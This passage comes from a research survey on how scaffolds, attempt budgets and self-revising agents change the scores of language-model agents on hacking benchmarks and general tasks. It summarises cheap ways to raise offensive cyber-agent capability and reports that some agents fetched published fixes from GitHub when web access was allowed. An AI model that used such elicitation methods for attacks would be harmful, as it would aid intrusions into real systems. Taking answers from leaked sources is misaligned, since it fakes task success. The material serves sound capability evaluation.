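The pattern continued with newer models on the full set of 920 tasks. With the $10 limit, Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 65.9%. Without the limit, Opus 4.6 scored 62.6%. An evaluator who saw only the scores under the limit would conclude that GPT-5.4 was far ahead.

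Shi, Rheem and colleagues also gave agents a second attempt at tasks they had failed. Each agent started with an empty history, a summary of its first attempt and an explanation of why that attempt had not passed the checks. The overall score rose from 34.1% to 41.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers credit the feedback, because agents that tried again without it tended to repeat their mistakes. Some of the feedback came from the benchmark's checks, so a user working on unfamiliar software might not be able to provide it.

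### Vendor scaffolds and a neutral one

In CyberGym-E2E, Sonnet 4.5 did better in its own developer's scaffold. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect with two other companies' models. Its 60 tasks, taken from 16 real programs, test one part of finding a vulnerability. The agent reads a program's source code and must write an input that sends the program down a specified path. A harmless equivalent is writing a calendar file that makes a program reach its warning about leap years. Each task is solvable, because automated testing has already found an input that works.

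In the version used to compare scaffolds, the agent had 24 hours and one attempt per task, and it could check how close its input had come. Kimi-K2.6 solved 16.7% of the tasks in its developer's scaffold, Kimi Code, and 3.7% in Terminus 2, a neutral scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max solved 13.3% in its developer's scaffold, Qwen Coder, and none in Terminus 2.

These percentages are based on small numbers of solved tasks. Kimi solved ten tasks in its developer's scaffold and one in Terminus 2, while Qwen solved eight and zero. The Kimi result is weaker evidence because Shi, Lin and colleagues left out runs that produced no score. One success at a rate of 3.7% implies that only 27 of the 60 runs in Terminus 2 counted. Two equally good scaffolds would fairly often differ by as much as ten out of 60 and one out of 27. The Qwen result is harder to attribute to chance, provided that most of its runs in Terminus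 2 received a score. The researchers warn against generalising from two models.

Their wider results provide stronger evidence that the scaffold matters, but weaken the case for vendor scaffolds. They also ran five models in both Terminus 2 and Claude Code:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's own scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.7% | – | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | – | 23.3% |
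| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | – | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |

All five models did better in Claude Code, by 14 to 32 percentage points, although none of them comes from Anthropic. Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max solved more than twice as many tasks there as in their own developers' scaffolds. The top model also changed with the scaffold, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus 2 to GLM-5.2 in Claude Code.

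The number of actions doesn't explain these gaps. In Terminus 2, Kimi-K2.6 typically made 242.5 tool calls per run, compared with 68 in Kimi Code, and checked its progress about six times as often, but it solved fewer tasks. Qwen3.7-Max, by contrast, was less active in Terminus 2. Shi, Lin and colleagues conclude that the scaffolds differ in how well they turn actions into solutions, but they don't identify the feature responsible.

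Kimi Code's advantage also depended on the progress check. Without the check, Kimi-K2.6 solved 3.8% of the tasks in Kimi Code and 3.6% in Terminus 2. With it, the score in Kimi Code rose to 16.7%, while the score in Terminus 2 barely changed. Kimi Code apparently helped the model use the check's feedback.

Settings within a single scaffold can matter almost as much as the choice of scaffold. With the progress check available, GLM-5.1 in Claude Code solved 25.0% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 38.3% at high. The 13-point difference equals the gap between Kimi Code and Terminus 2. Shi, Lin and colleagues used each model's default effort, and one company's default may involve more reasoning than another's.

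### What else changes with the scaffold

When an evaluator replaces one scaffold with another, the tools, the amount of text and the stopping rule usually change too. CVE-Bench is a good example, since its three scaffolds shared a model, a set of tasks and a limit of 30 rounds. Where the two settings differ, the table gives the range:

| Average per attempt | Cy-Agent (simple loop) | AutoGPT | T-Agent (team) |
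|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 142,000–143,000 | 284,000–341,000 | 627,000–643,000 |
| Output tokens | 28,000–30,000 | 12,000 | 8,000–9,000 |
| Cost | $0.60–0.70 | $0.80–1.00 | $1.70 |

The limit of 30 rounds did not give the scaffolds equal budgets. A round in the simple loop is one action, while a round in the team consists of a supervisor's order and a specialist's attempt to carry it out, which can take many actions. The team processed more than four times as much input per attempt as the simple loop.

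Nobody has compared the scaffolds at equal cost. Five attempts by the team cost about $8.50, enough for 12 to 14 attempts by the simple loop. Those extra attempts might not have helped much, since Fan and colleagues found that a similarly minimal agent gained only 1.4 percentage points on average with 16 attempts instead of four. Longer attempts might have helped more, since Zhu and colleagues found the simple loop's exploration within each attempt lacking.

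Zhu and colleagues also connected sqlmap to the team's SQL specialist. Stealing data from a database accounted for 68% of the team's successes in the zero-day setting and 30% in the one-day setting, while AutoGPT had no successes of that type. Part of the team's score is therefore due to sqlmap, which existed long before language models could use it. Access to sqlmap was not enough, however, because the simple loop also tried to use it on most of the tasks. Even the team used it poorly at times. In one run, sqlmap confirmed a flaw, but the supervisor then told the specialist to continue without it, and twelve attempts failed before the agents went back to sqlmap and succeeded.

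A fairer test would give every scaffold the same tools and the same instructions for using them. This would better isolate the effect of the loop, but it would be a worse measure of the scaffolds as people use them, since a good selection of tools is one of the main things a scaffold offers. Evaluators should keep a scaffold's own tools when measuring how dangerous an agent is, but give teams and single agents the same tools when testing whether teams are better.

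The stopping rules were also unequal. AutoGPT could use the benchmark's grader to check whether its attack had worked, and was instructed to continue until it had. The simple loop had no such check and could declare success only once, so declaring it after a partial result ended the attempt. This difference could explain some of the advantage that Zhu and colleagues attribute to self-criticism.

Training is a harder problem, because outsiders can't see it. A company may train its model inside its own scaffold, so the model learns that scaffold's tools and formats. A low score in another scaffold could then reflect the model's unfamiliarity with it more than the scaffold's quality. In CyberGym-E2E, every model ran in its own developer's scaffold, and only Sonnet 4.5 also ran in another. Some of Sonnet 4.5's advantage in Claude Code may therefore come from training, in addition to the way it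 read files.

Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max did best on SWE-Test in Claude Code, another company's product, which suggests that familiarity with the developer's own scaffold is not decisive. Training may still have had an effect, because their developers may have trained them to work in Claude Code too, given how many programmers use it. Some commercial scaffolds also work poorly with some models. Qwen3.7-Max scored 30.0% in Claude Code but only 1.7% in OpenAI's Codex, on the same tasks and with the same progress check.

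## Improving the scaffold while the model stays fixed

Most of the comparisons on vulnerability benchmarks used existing scaffolds with little or no modification. An evaluator can instead keep the model fixed, improve its scaffold or give the agent more attempts, and measure how much the score rises. The increase indicates how much more someone with a little time and money could get out of the same model.

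### Five weeks of work on a simple agent

InterCode-CTF is a benchmark of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles at high-school level. Phuong and colleagues had reported a score of 29% on it, and other researchers 40% and 72%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, reported 95% with a ReAct loop, a planning step and up to five attempts per task.

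These scores come from different models, numbers of attempts and selections of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, most of which needed online resources that were no longer available. If all 15 had counted as failures, their score would have been 81%, which is still above the 72% of EnIGMA, an agent with more elaborate tools. Their best version also used a second model, o1-preview, to write the plans. The fairest comparison is therefore between their results for GPT-4o alone:

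| GPT-4o in | Attempts per task | Turns per attempt | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scaffold | 1 | 10 | 26 (31%) |
| First scaffold | 10 | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| Revised scaffold | 5 | 30 | 79 (93%) |

The revised scaffold solved nearly twice as many tasks in half as many attempts. Little of this improvement came from allowing more turns per attempt. When o1-preview wrote the plans, cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 reduced the number of solved tasks only from 81 to 77.

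The first scaffold was a low starting point because it showed the model only its last five actions and cut every result to 500 characters. The revised one kept the whole history, allowed 3,500 characters per result, made the model reply in a fixed format and included software that the model had tried to use. When the researchers removed features one at a time, the agent solved eight fewer tasks without the fixed reply format, and no other change to the scaffold lowered the total by more than four. They did not test removing the longer history, so it may have contributed a good deal.

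*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that these five weeks of work raised GPT-4o's result from 40% to 92%. But the 40% was the older GPT-4's result, so the comparison is partly between models. GPT-4o itself went from 51% to 93%.

Some of the answers may have been in the models' training text. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that an agent sometimes submitted the answer to a different task in the benchmark. When they told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks seemed straightforward. GPT-4o would have memorized the same answers whichever scaffold it ran in, so memorization probably accounts for only a small part of the increase.

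A more serious problem is that the researchers read the logs of failed runs, fixed the problems they found and then scored the agent on the same tasks. The 93% score is good evidence that GPT-4o could solve more of these puzzles than it did with the first scaffold, but it is probably higher than the agent would score on new puzzles of the same kind.

### Asking outside teams

In March 2025 Palisade held a contest with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, to see how well other people could get current models to perform. It offered $7,500 in prizes. The 20 puzzles covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and agents could solve them without connecting to another machine.

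The organisers chose puzzles that they expected Palisade's own planning agent to solve about half of. Four of the seven agents, including Palisade's second entry, solved 19, and a fifth solved 18. Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing for these scores, but the planning agent solved 14, so the puzzles were also easier than the organisers had intended.

The four leading agents took very different amounts of work to build. The team behind CAI, the fastest of them, spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools, and Palisade's second entry was Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of puzzle. CAI's developers, in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), interpret the tied scores as a sign that agents had reached a ceiling on standard puzzles and now differed mainly in speed. Because so many agents came within one puzzle of a perfect score, the test can't show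 whether the extra hours were worthwhile.

The agents' scores diverged in a harder contest the following week. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, the Claude Code entry five and the planning agent two. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffolds to do. The Claude Code entry therefore solved about a quarter of the challenges it was equipped to attempt. Someone who saw only its overall score might have blamed the model for a limitation of the scaffold.

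Petrov and Volkov do not report which models the teams used, so these contests can't isolate the effect of the scaffold. There were also only five outside teams, as none of the nine security start-ups Palisade invited accepted. A contest like this can cheaply show that an earlier estimate was too low, but if nobody beats the estimate, that may be because few good teams entered.

### What eight GPU-hours can buy

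An attacker can also leave much of the work of improving an agent to the agent itself. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, in which the attacker has an openly available model and a fixed amount of computing power. The attacker gets no help from experts or stronger models, so any improvement must come from the model itself and the computing power. The attacker can use that power to make more attempts, allow more turns per attempt, revise the prompt after a failure, retrain the model on its own successes, or reorganise the agent's workflow. None of the seven earlier evaluations the paper reviewed had tested the last three options.

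The value of each option depends on whether the target can return to its original state. An agent analysing a file on its own computer can start again as often as the budget allows. Wei and colleagues call such an environment non-stateful and measure success in it with pass@k. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, because each attempt affects the next. In stateful environments they allow only one attempt and use pass@1, so the attacker must improve the agent beforehand or give it more turns within that attempt.

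The researchers tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model, on InterCode-CTF. They removed ten tasks they considered unsolvable and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks, with one attempt of up to 20 turns at each.

The best method, revising the prompt after each failure, improved on this baseline by more than 40% with eight hours of computing on an H100, a graphics processor used to run large models. As a relative gain, that means a score of at least 81%, or about 29 of the 36 tasks instead of 21. The computing cost less than $36.

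However, this compares many attempts with one. Eight GPU-hours allowed up to 33 ordinary attempts per task, or 15 with a revised prompt each time. Ordinary retries would also have raised the score, so the 40% does not measure the effect of revision alone. Wei and colleagues also report that revision solved more tasks than the same number of ordinary attempts, which is better evidence that the agent learned something from its failures.

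A small compute budget improved the agent less in the stateful setting. Raising the turn limit beyond 40 did not help, and the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Each round of workflow changes took about two GPU-hours, mostly to test the new version on the development tasks, and the final test took another 1.3, so eight GPU-hours allowed only three rounds. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators assess stateful and non-stateful environments separately.

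Their retraining experiment changed the model as well as the agent, so it provides little evidence about scaffolds, but it does show that one change can affect pass@1 and pass@k differently. Training for longer on 33 successful runs raised pass@1 on the development tasks but lowered pass@k, because the model's attempts became more alike. The version that is better against a target that allows one attempt may therefore be worse against one that resets and allows repeated attempts.

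### Revising the scaffold after each failure

In CyberEvolver, Fan and colleagues extended this idea from the prompt to most of the scaffold. Each task begins with a minimal agent. If it fails, a language model diagnoses the failure from the log and produces revised scaffolds, which are then run on the same task. This continues until the first success, for at most 16 attempts. The main comparison is with the original agent, which also gets 16 attempts but never changes.

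The researchers tested four open models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B) on university-level puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, on the 33 simulated break-ins of AutoPenBench, and on CVE-Bench with and without descriptions of the flaws. That makes 16 combinations of model and test. The results for Kimi-K2.5 on 192 of the NYU puzzles show the pattern:

| Kimi-K2.5 in | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Score |
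|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 1 | 58 on average | 30.4% |
| Unchanged agent | 4 | 74 on average | 38.6% |
| Unchanged agent | 16 | 76 | 39.6% |
| Agent that keeps written notes on its failures | 16 | 83 | 43.2% |
| CyberEvolver | 16 | 105 | 54.7% |

The unchanged agent never solved 116 of the 192 puzzles. On the other 76, it succeeded in about 77% of attempts (30.4 / 39.6). Increasing the number of attempts from four to 16 added only about two solved puzzles, while revising the scaffold added 29.

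Across all 16 combinations, CyberEvolver scored an average of 13.6 percentage points higher than the unchanged agent did after 16 attempts. The unchanged agent's score rose only 1.4 points between four and 16 attempts. CyberEvolver's gain varied greatly. With Qwen3-235B, it raised the number of AutoPenBench tasks solved from eight to 21 out of 33, a gain of 39 points, whereas two models gained only five points on CVE-Bench with descriptions. Without AutoPenBench, the average gain would be 11 points. For five of the CVE-Bench combinations, the appendix lists one fewer task solved by CyberEvolver than the main results do. If the appendix is right, the overall average gain is 12.8 points.

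The unchanged agent kept improving on CVE-Bench with descriptions, gaining between 2.7 and 5.4 points from the extra 12 attempts. CyberEvolver's advantage was also smallest there. A description may give an agent enough direction for repeated attempts to eventually succeed, although four models on 40 tasks are too little evidence to be sure.

Changing the scaffold did not by itself guarantee a gain. Fan and colleagues adapted HGM, a software engineering method that lets a model rewrite its own agent, and gave it 640 attempts on the 40 tasks of CVE-Bench without descriptions, or 16 per task. With Kimi-K2.5, all of HGM's versions together solved ten tasks, compared with eight for the unchanged agent given the same number of attempts and 15 for CyberEvolver. Most of HGM's changes added tools that repeated what the agent could already do from the command line. Keeping written notes about failures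 helped on the NYU puzzles, but on AutoPenBench Kimi-K2.5 solved two fewer tasks with the notes than with the unchanged agent.

Fan and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents had memorised solutions. They blocked general internet access during the tests and checked successful runs for answers that appeared before any real work on the task. The agents generally spent many steps inspecting the target first, so simple recall is unlikely to explain their success. The researchers acknowledge that training on public solutions may still have helped.

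### When a fixed score is a lower bound

Let S(m, s, b) be the success rate of model m in scaffold s with budget b. Suppose that an evaluator tests scaffold s₀, and that an attacker can choose from a set of scaffolds A that includes s₀. Then, with at least the same budget, the attacker's best result satisfies:

max S(m, s, b) ≥ S(m, s₀, b), where the maximum is over all s in A

A score from one fixed scaffold is therefore a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve, but it doesn't show how far the score is below the maximum. In the studies above, scores rose by 42 percentage points for GPT-4o on easy puzzles, starting from a poor scaffold, and by about 14 points for the newer open models, starting from a minimal scaffold that already had 16 attempts. There is no reason to expect either gain to hold for another model or test, so evaluators can't correct a score by adding a standard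 allowance for elicitation.

Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to increase the attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. This is a sensible minimum, and would have caught cases such as Opus 4.5 on CyberGym-E2E, where a spending limit hid much of the model's capability. But CyberEvolver's results show that a score can stop rising because of the scaffold's limits. Kimi-K2.5 had almost stopped improving at 39.6% with the unchanged scaffold, but reached 54.7% with an improved one within the same number of attempts.

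The lower-bound argument also depends on conditions that an evaluator has to check. The attacker must have access to the same model, and any safeguards the evaluator switched off must be off for the attacker too. The attacker's targets must be about as difficult as the test tasks. Leaked answers, a faulty grader or luck must not have inflated the measured score. The attacker must also get as many attempts as the test allowed, because a pass@16 score from puzzles that reset is not a lower bound for an attacker who is locked out after one attempt.

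The effort an evaluator should put into finding a better scaffold depends on which attackers they are worried about. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Under this template, limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, while sophisticated ones call for a more thorough effort, up to the best known methods. Wei and colleagues' results complicate this distinction a little. Their improvements cost $36 and needed no expert advice during the process, so a method that once took skill may become available to less skilled attackers as software.

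### Why an adapted score measures something else

CyberEvolver can produce a different scaffold for every puzzle, each shaped by failures on that same puzzle, and it gets credit if any of up to 16 attempts succeeds. The 54.7% in the table therefore measures what share of targets a system can eventually defeat if it can practise on each one and find out whether it has succeeded, not the success rate of any one agent. A fixed agent's pass@1 score measures how often it succeeds on a target it has never seen.

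Wei and colleagues argue that attackers often get clear feedback, because it is usually obvious whether a password or signature works. An attacker who can install their own copy of a program can also practise on it without anyone noticing. The adapted score is much less relevant to an attack on a single live system that changes with each attempt. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's fixed score is a larger mistake than comparing pass@5 with pass@1, because the adapted score reflects feedback and revisions as well as retries.

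Fan and colleagues did not study whether a scaffold revised for one target also works on others, but their results for a different method, ACE, suggest that it may not. ACE, which produced the written notes, normally builds a single set of notes across all the tasks in a benchmark. With these shared notes, it scored higher than the unchanged agent's pass@4 in only six of the 16 combinations and lower in nine. The two agents differed in other ways, but lessons from one security task evidently did not transfer reliably to the next.

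### Overfitting, held-out tasks and equal budgets

Choosing a scaffold by its score can make that score misleading, even when nobody tailors the scaffold to particular tasks. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on 36 spreadsheet tasks, and each scaffold has a 50% chance of solving any given task. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 63% on average through luck alone. On new tasks, its score will fall back to about 50%.

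Testing on tasks held out until the final run exposes this error. Wei and colleagues developed the retrained model and the reorganised workflows on 54 tasks and held out the other 36 for testing. Their largest gain came from prompt revision, which used failures on the test tasks themselves, as an attacker might, so their headline figure measures performance after adaptation to those tasks. They also chose each method's best result by its test score, which could slightly overstate the gains. The 36 tasks come from one benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of target.

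The safety case template recommends improving the agent on a development set until it no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings little benefit. Even then, held-out tasks from the same benchmark can reveal overfitting to particular tasks, but not to the benchmark's format. Palisade's planning agent, which had solved nearly all of InterCode-CTF, solved two of 62 challenges in the second contest. Those challenges were harder, but most also required connecting to other machines, which the agent had never needed to do before.

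Giving every agent the same number of attempts prevents a different error, crediting the scaffold with gains that come from extra attempts. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, noted that people and agents can rarely solve such puzzles in a single attempt, so almost any agent will look better with more attempts. Fan and colleagues' comparison with the unchanged agent is fair in this respect, since both had up to 16 attempts. Their comparison with human-designed agents is weaker, because those agents had only four. On CVE-Bench without descriptions, Kimi-K2.5 solved 14 tasks in a human-designed team of agents and 15 with CyberEvolver. Fan and colleagues argue that fixed agents gain little after four attempts, but they measured this only for their own minimal agent.

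Methods given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of compute. CyberEvolver used 17.5% fewer tokens than the unchanged agent on average, partly because it stopped earlier on tasks it solved. Fan and colleagues describe these totals as sums over the attempts, so the totals may omit the extra model calls that diagnose failures and rewrite the scaffold. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each method the same number of GPU-hours. One attempt with a revised prompt used about as many GPU-hours as two ordinary attempts, and revision still performed better.

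Neither measure includes the human work of building a scaffold before the test. Token counts leave out CAI's 500 hours and Palisade's five weeks, although an attacker without a published scaffold would have to spend similar time. Once someone releases the scaffold, others can use it with almost none of that work, so a budget comparison that counts only computing becomes more realistic.

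## Comparing scaffolds on general tasks

If scaffolds mattered less as models improved, an evaluator could test a new model in any reasonable scaffold and expect a score close to its best. Comparisons on security benchmarks can't show whether this is happening, because most cover few models or change the tools and budget along with the scaffold. Researchers have run larger and better-controlled comparisons on general questions, programming and puzzle games. Their results disagree, partly because they compared different kinds of scaffold.

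### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

The most direct test is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by Jason Starace. He pre-registered the study, publishing his predictions and methods before he collected the data. He predicted that leading models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds than mid-tier ones. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models on 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Each model had three attempts per question in a ReAct loop, a Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold and a plan-then-execute scaffold.

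The Level 2 scores below leave out runs that a software defect ended early. The last column shows the gap if those runs count as failures.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan-then-execute | Largest gap | Gap with defective runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 10 points |
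| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest gap. At Level 1, however, the Claude models followed the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models. Starace rejected the prediction because the differences at Level 2 contradicted it.

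The defect makes the size of Opus's gap uncertain. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library did not recognise, which ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. These included 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater. The gap is 14 points if all 43 would have failed anyway and 31 if all would have succeeded. The 28-point figure is correct if they would have succeeded as often as the other runs. They may have succeeded less often, because the error tended to occur after the scaffold had removed earlier web pages from a long history, and long runs are probably more common on hard questions.

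The largest gap also tends to overstate the effect of the scaffold, because the best and worst of three scores would differ by chance alone. For GPT-5.5, no difference between any two scaffolds was statistically significant.

Unequal tools are a more serious problem. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had web search and an editor. Opus's 28 points therefore reflect both the loop and the tools. Only the two structured scaffolds had identical tools. At Level 2, again excluding the defective runs, their scores differed by one point for Opus, about four for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. At Level 1, they differed by 25 points for Haiku and by no more than three for any other model.

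That is much closer to what Starace predicted, with Gemini as the exception. His study is good evidence that changing the scaffold and its tools can greatly alter a strong model's score, but much weaker evidence against the idea that strong models depend less on the design of the loop.

ReAct's tools may also have contributed to its poor recovery from errors. At Level 2, agents in ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per run, compared with nine and six in the other two scaffolds. In runs where a tool call failed, they reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for plan-then-execute. Starace suggests that a rater can catch an error and that a written plan can still be followed after one, but he did not test either explanation.

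The models also ran without their reasoning mode. Starace had planned to use it but didn't because the cost was unpredictable. The gaps might have been smaller with reasoning on.

### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

In February 2026 METR checked whether its own general scaffolds were making models look weaker than they are. Companies put a lot of work into scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, so their models might do best in those. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It had already tested Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and it then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks.

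To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled the results and compared the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost an even split. Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages indicate how confident METR can be about which scaffold is better. A test of this kind can miss a modest difference, so the results don't establish that the scaffolds are equally good.

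METR looked for ways the comparison might be unfair to the commercial scaffolds. It corrected scores where its grader had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code was still improving near the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. METR's researcher still thought a prompt not to give up early might help the commercial scaffolds moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex might work better in Codex than GPT-5 did.

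METR also compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to work better for that model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. In addition, people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help even though there was no user.

Most studies of this kind don't measure how much a score varies between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this by running the same model in the same scaffold again. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real faults in open-source software. Its scaffolds were Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and never shortens its history. Barbaste and colleagues had noted that mini-SWE-agent's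 reported scores were similar to those of much larger scaffolds, though it has only about 100 lines of code, but those scores came from different models and dates.

Liu and Han also cut off web access. In early runs that allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

The seven models' scores on the 45 hardest tasks are below. Each score is an average over runs, and the gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

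| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% | 4 points |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% | 7 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% | 9 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% | 8 points |

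The best scaffold varies by model, and averaged over all seven models the scaffolds are statistically indistinguishable. Most of the gaps between scaffolds could be due to chance, since two runs of the same set-up sometimes differed by three tasks, each worth 2.2 points. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent.

The gap between scaffolds is smallest for the strongest model, as one would expect if scaffolds matter less for stronger models. But it is largest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the better models, and it appeared again when Liu and Han repeated the runs. OpenCode solved 27 tasks both times, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

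A larger set of 445 easier tasks gave more precise estimates. Averaged over the four models tested on it, scores in Claude Code, a commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line scaffold, differed by only 0.2 points. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in either of those scaffolds. In OpenCode, its responses often hit a length limit, and the scaffold did not prompt it to continue. A small fault in how a scaffold handles one model's responses can affect scores more than all the other differences between a 100-line scaffold and a commercial product.

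Scaffolds seem to have mattered more for older models on SWE-bench Verified. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% on the 391 easier tasks it completed in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds. The drop from a 29-point gap to a two-point gap is weaker evidence of a shrinking effect than it appears, because the two studies used different tasks and set-ups, the 29 points may include forms of elicitation other than the scaffold, and Opus 5.5 had only about seven points left to gain.

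*RoadmapBench* (2026) avoids the last problem because its tasks, upgrading software from one version to another, are hard even for leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31.3% in Terminus 2 and 32.2% in OpenHands, while the gaps for mid- and lower-tier models were three to ten points. Most of those models did better in OpenHands, which labels each tool's inputs clearly, but two did better in Terminus 2, where the model sends several commands at once. This is better evidence that strong programming models have become less sensitive to the choice between working scaffolds, although it rests on one top model.

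### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

Other tests produced much larger effects with recent models. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The team behind it had built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that it could compare models on equal terms. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini found that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team confirmed his finding and published these scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

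| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Carlini also found faults in the grading. On tasks with exact answers, the grader rejected tiny rounding differences. Other tasks were vague enough to allow several valid answers, but the grader accepted only one. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset that was no longer online. This raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%.

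Of the 53-point rise, 36 points came from changing the scaffold and 17 from correcting the grading. The team did not publish a corrected score for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, so the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code under correct grading is unknown. It could be larger than 36 points, because Opus 4.5 in Claude Code often used valid methods that the grader did not account for.

A follow-up, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), shows that the scaffold also changed how the models worked. Opus 4.5 read results from images in 3% of cases in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 did so in 1% of cases in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. The study attributes most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to failures of fallback methods. The models may have been able to find the answers more reliably, but CORE-Agent steered them away from doing so.

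The team chose a single scaffold for fairness, but this produced a misleading ranking. Opus 4.5 scored nine points lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but far higher in Claude Code.

### When the ranking of models changes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found similar reversals in October 2026. They ran four models in four general-purpose scaffolds, with the same tool permissions and budgets and four attempts per task. Two of the models changed places on two of the benchmarks:

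| Average score | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| 45 SWE-bench tasks: DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| 45 SWE-bench tasks: MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |
| LOCA-Bench: DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 50.7% | 31.0% |
| LOCA-Bench: MiniMax M3 | 87.0% | 21.0% |

On the SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek leads in Codex and MiniMax leads in OpenCode. DeepSeek's lead is small enough to be due to chance, but MiniMax's 31-point lead is not. Kimi K2.7 came second of the four models in OpenCode, with 48.9%, and last in Codex, with 10.6%. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long documents, MiniMax leads in Codex and DeepSeek leads in OpenCode. This reversal could not have been predicted from the SWE-bench results, so "MiniMax suits OpenCode" is true only of particular tasks.

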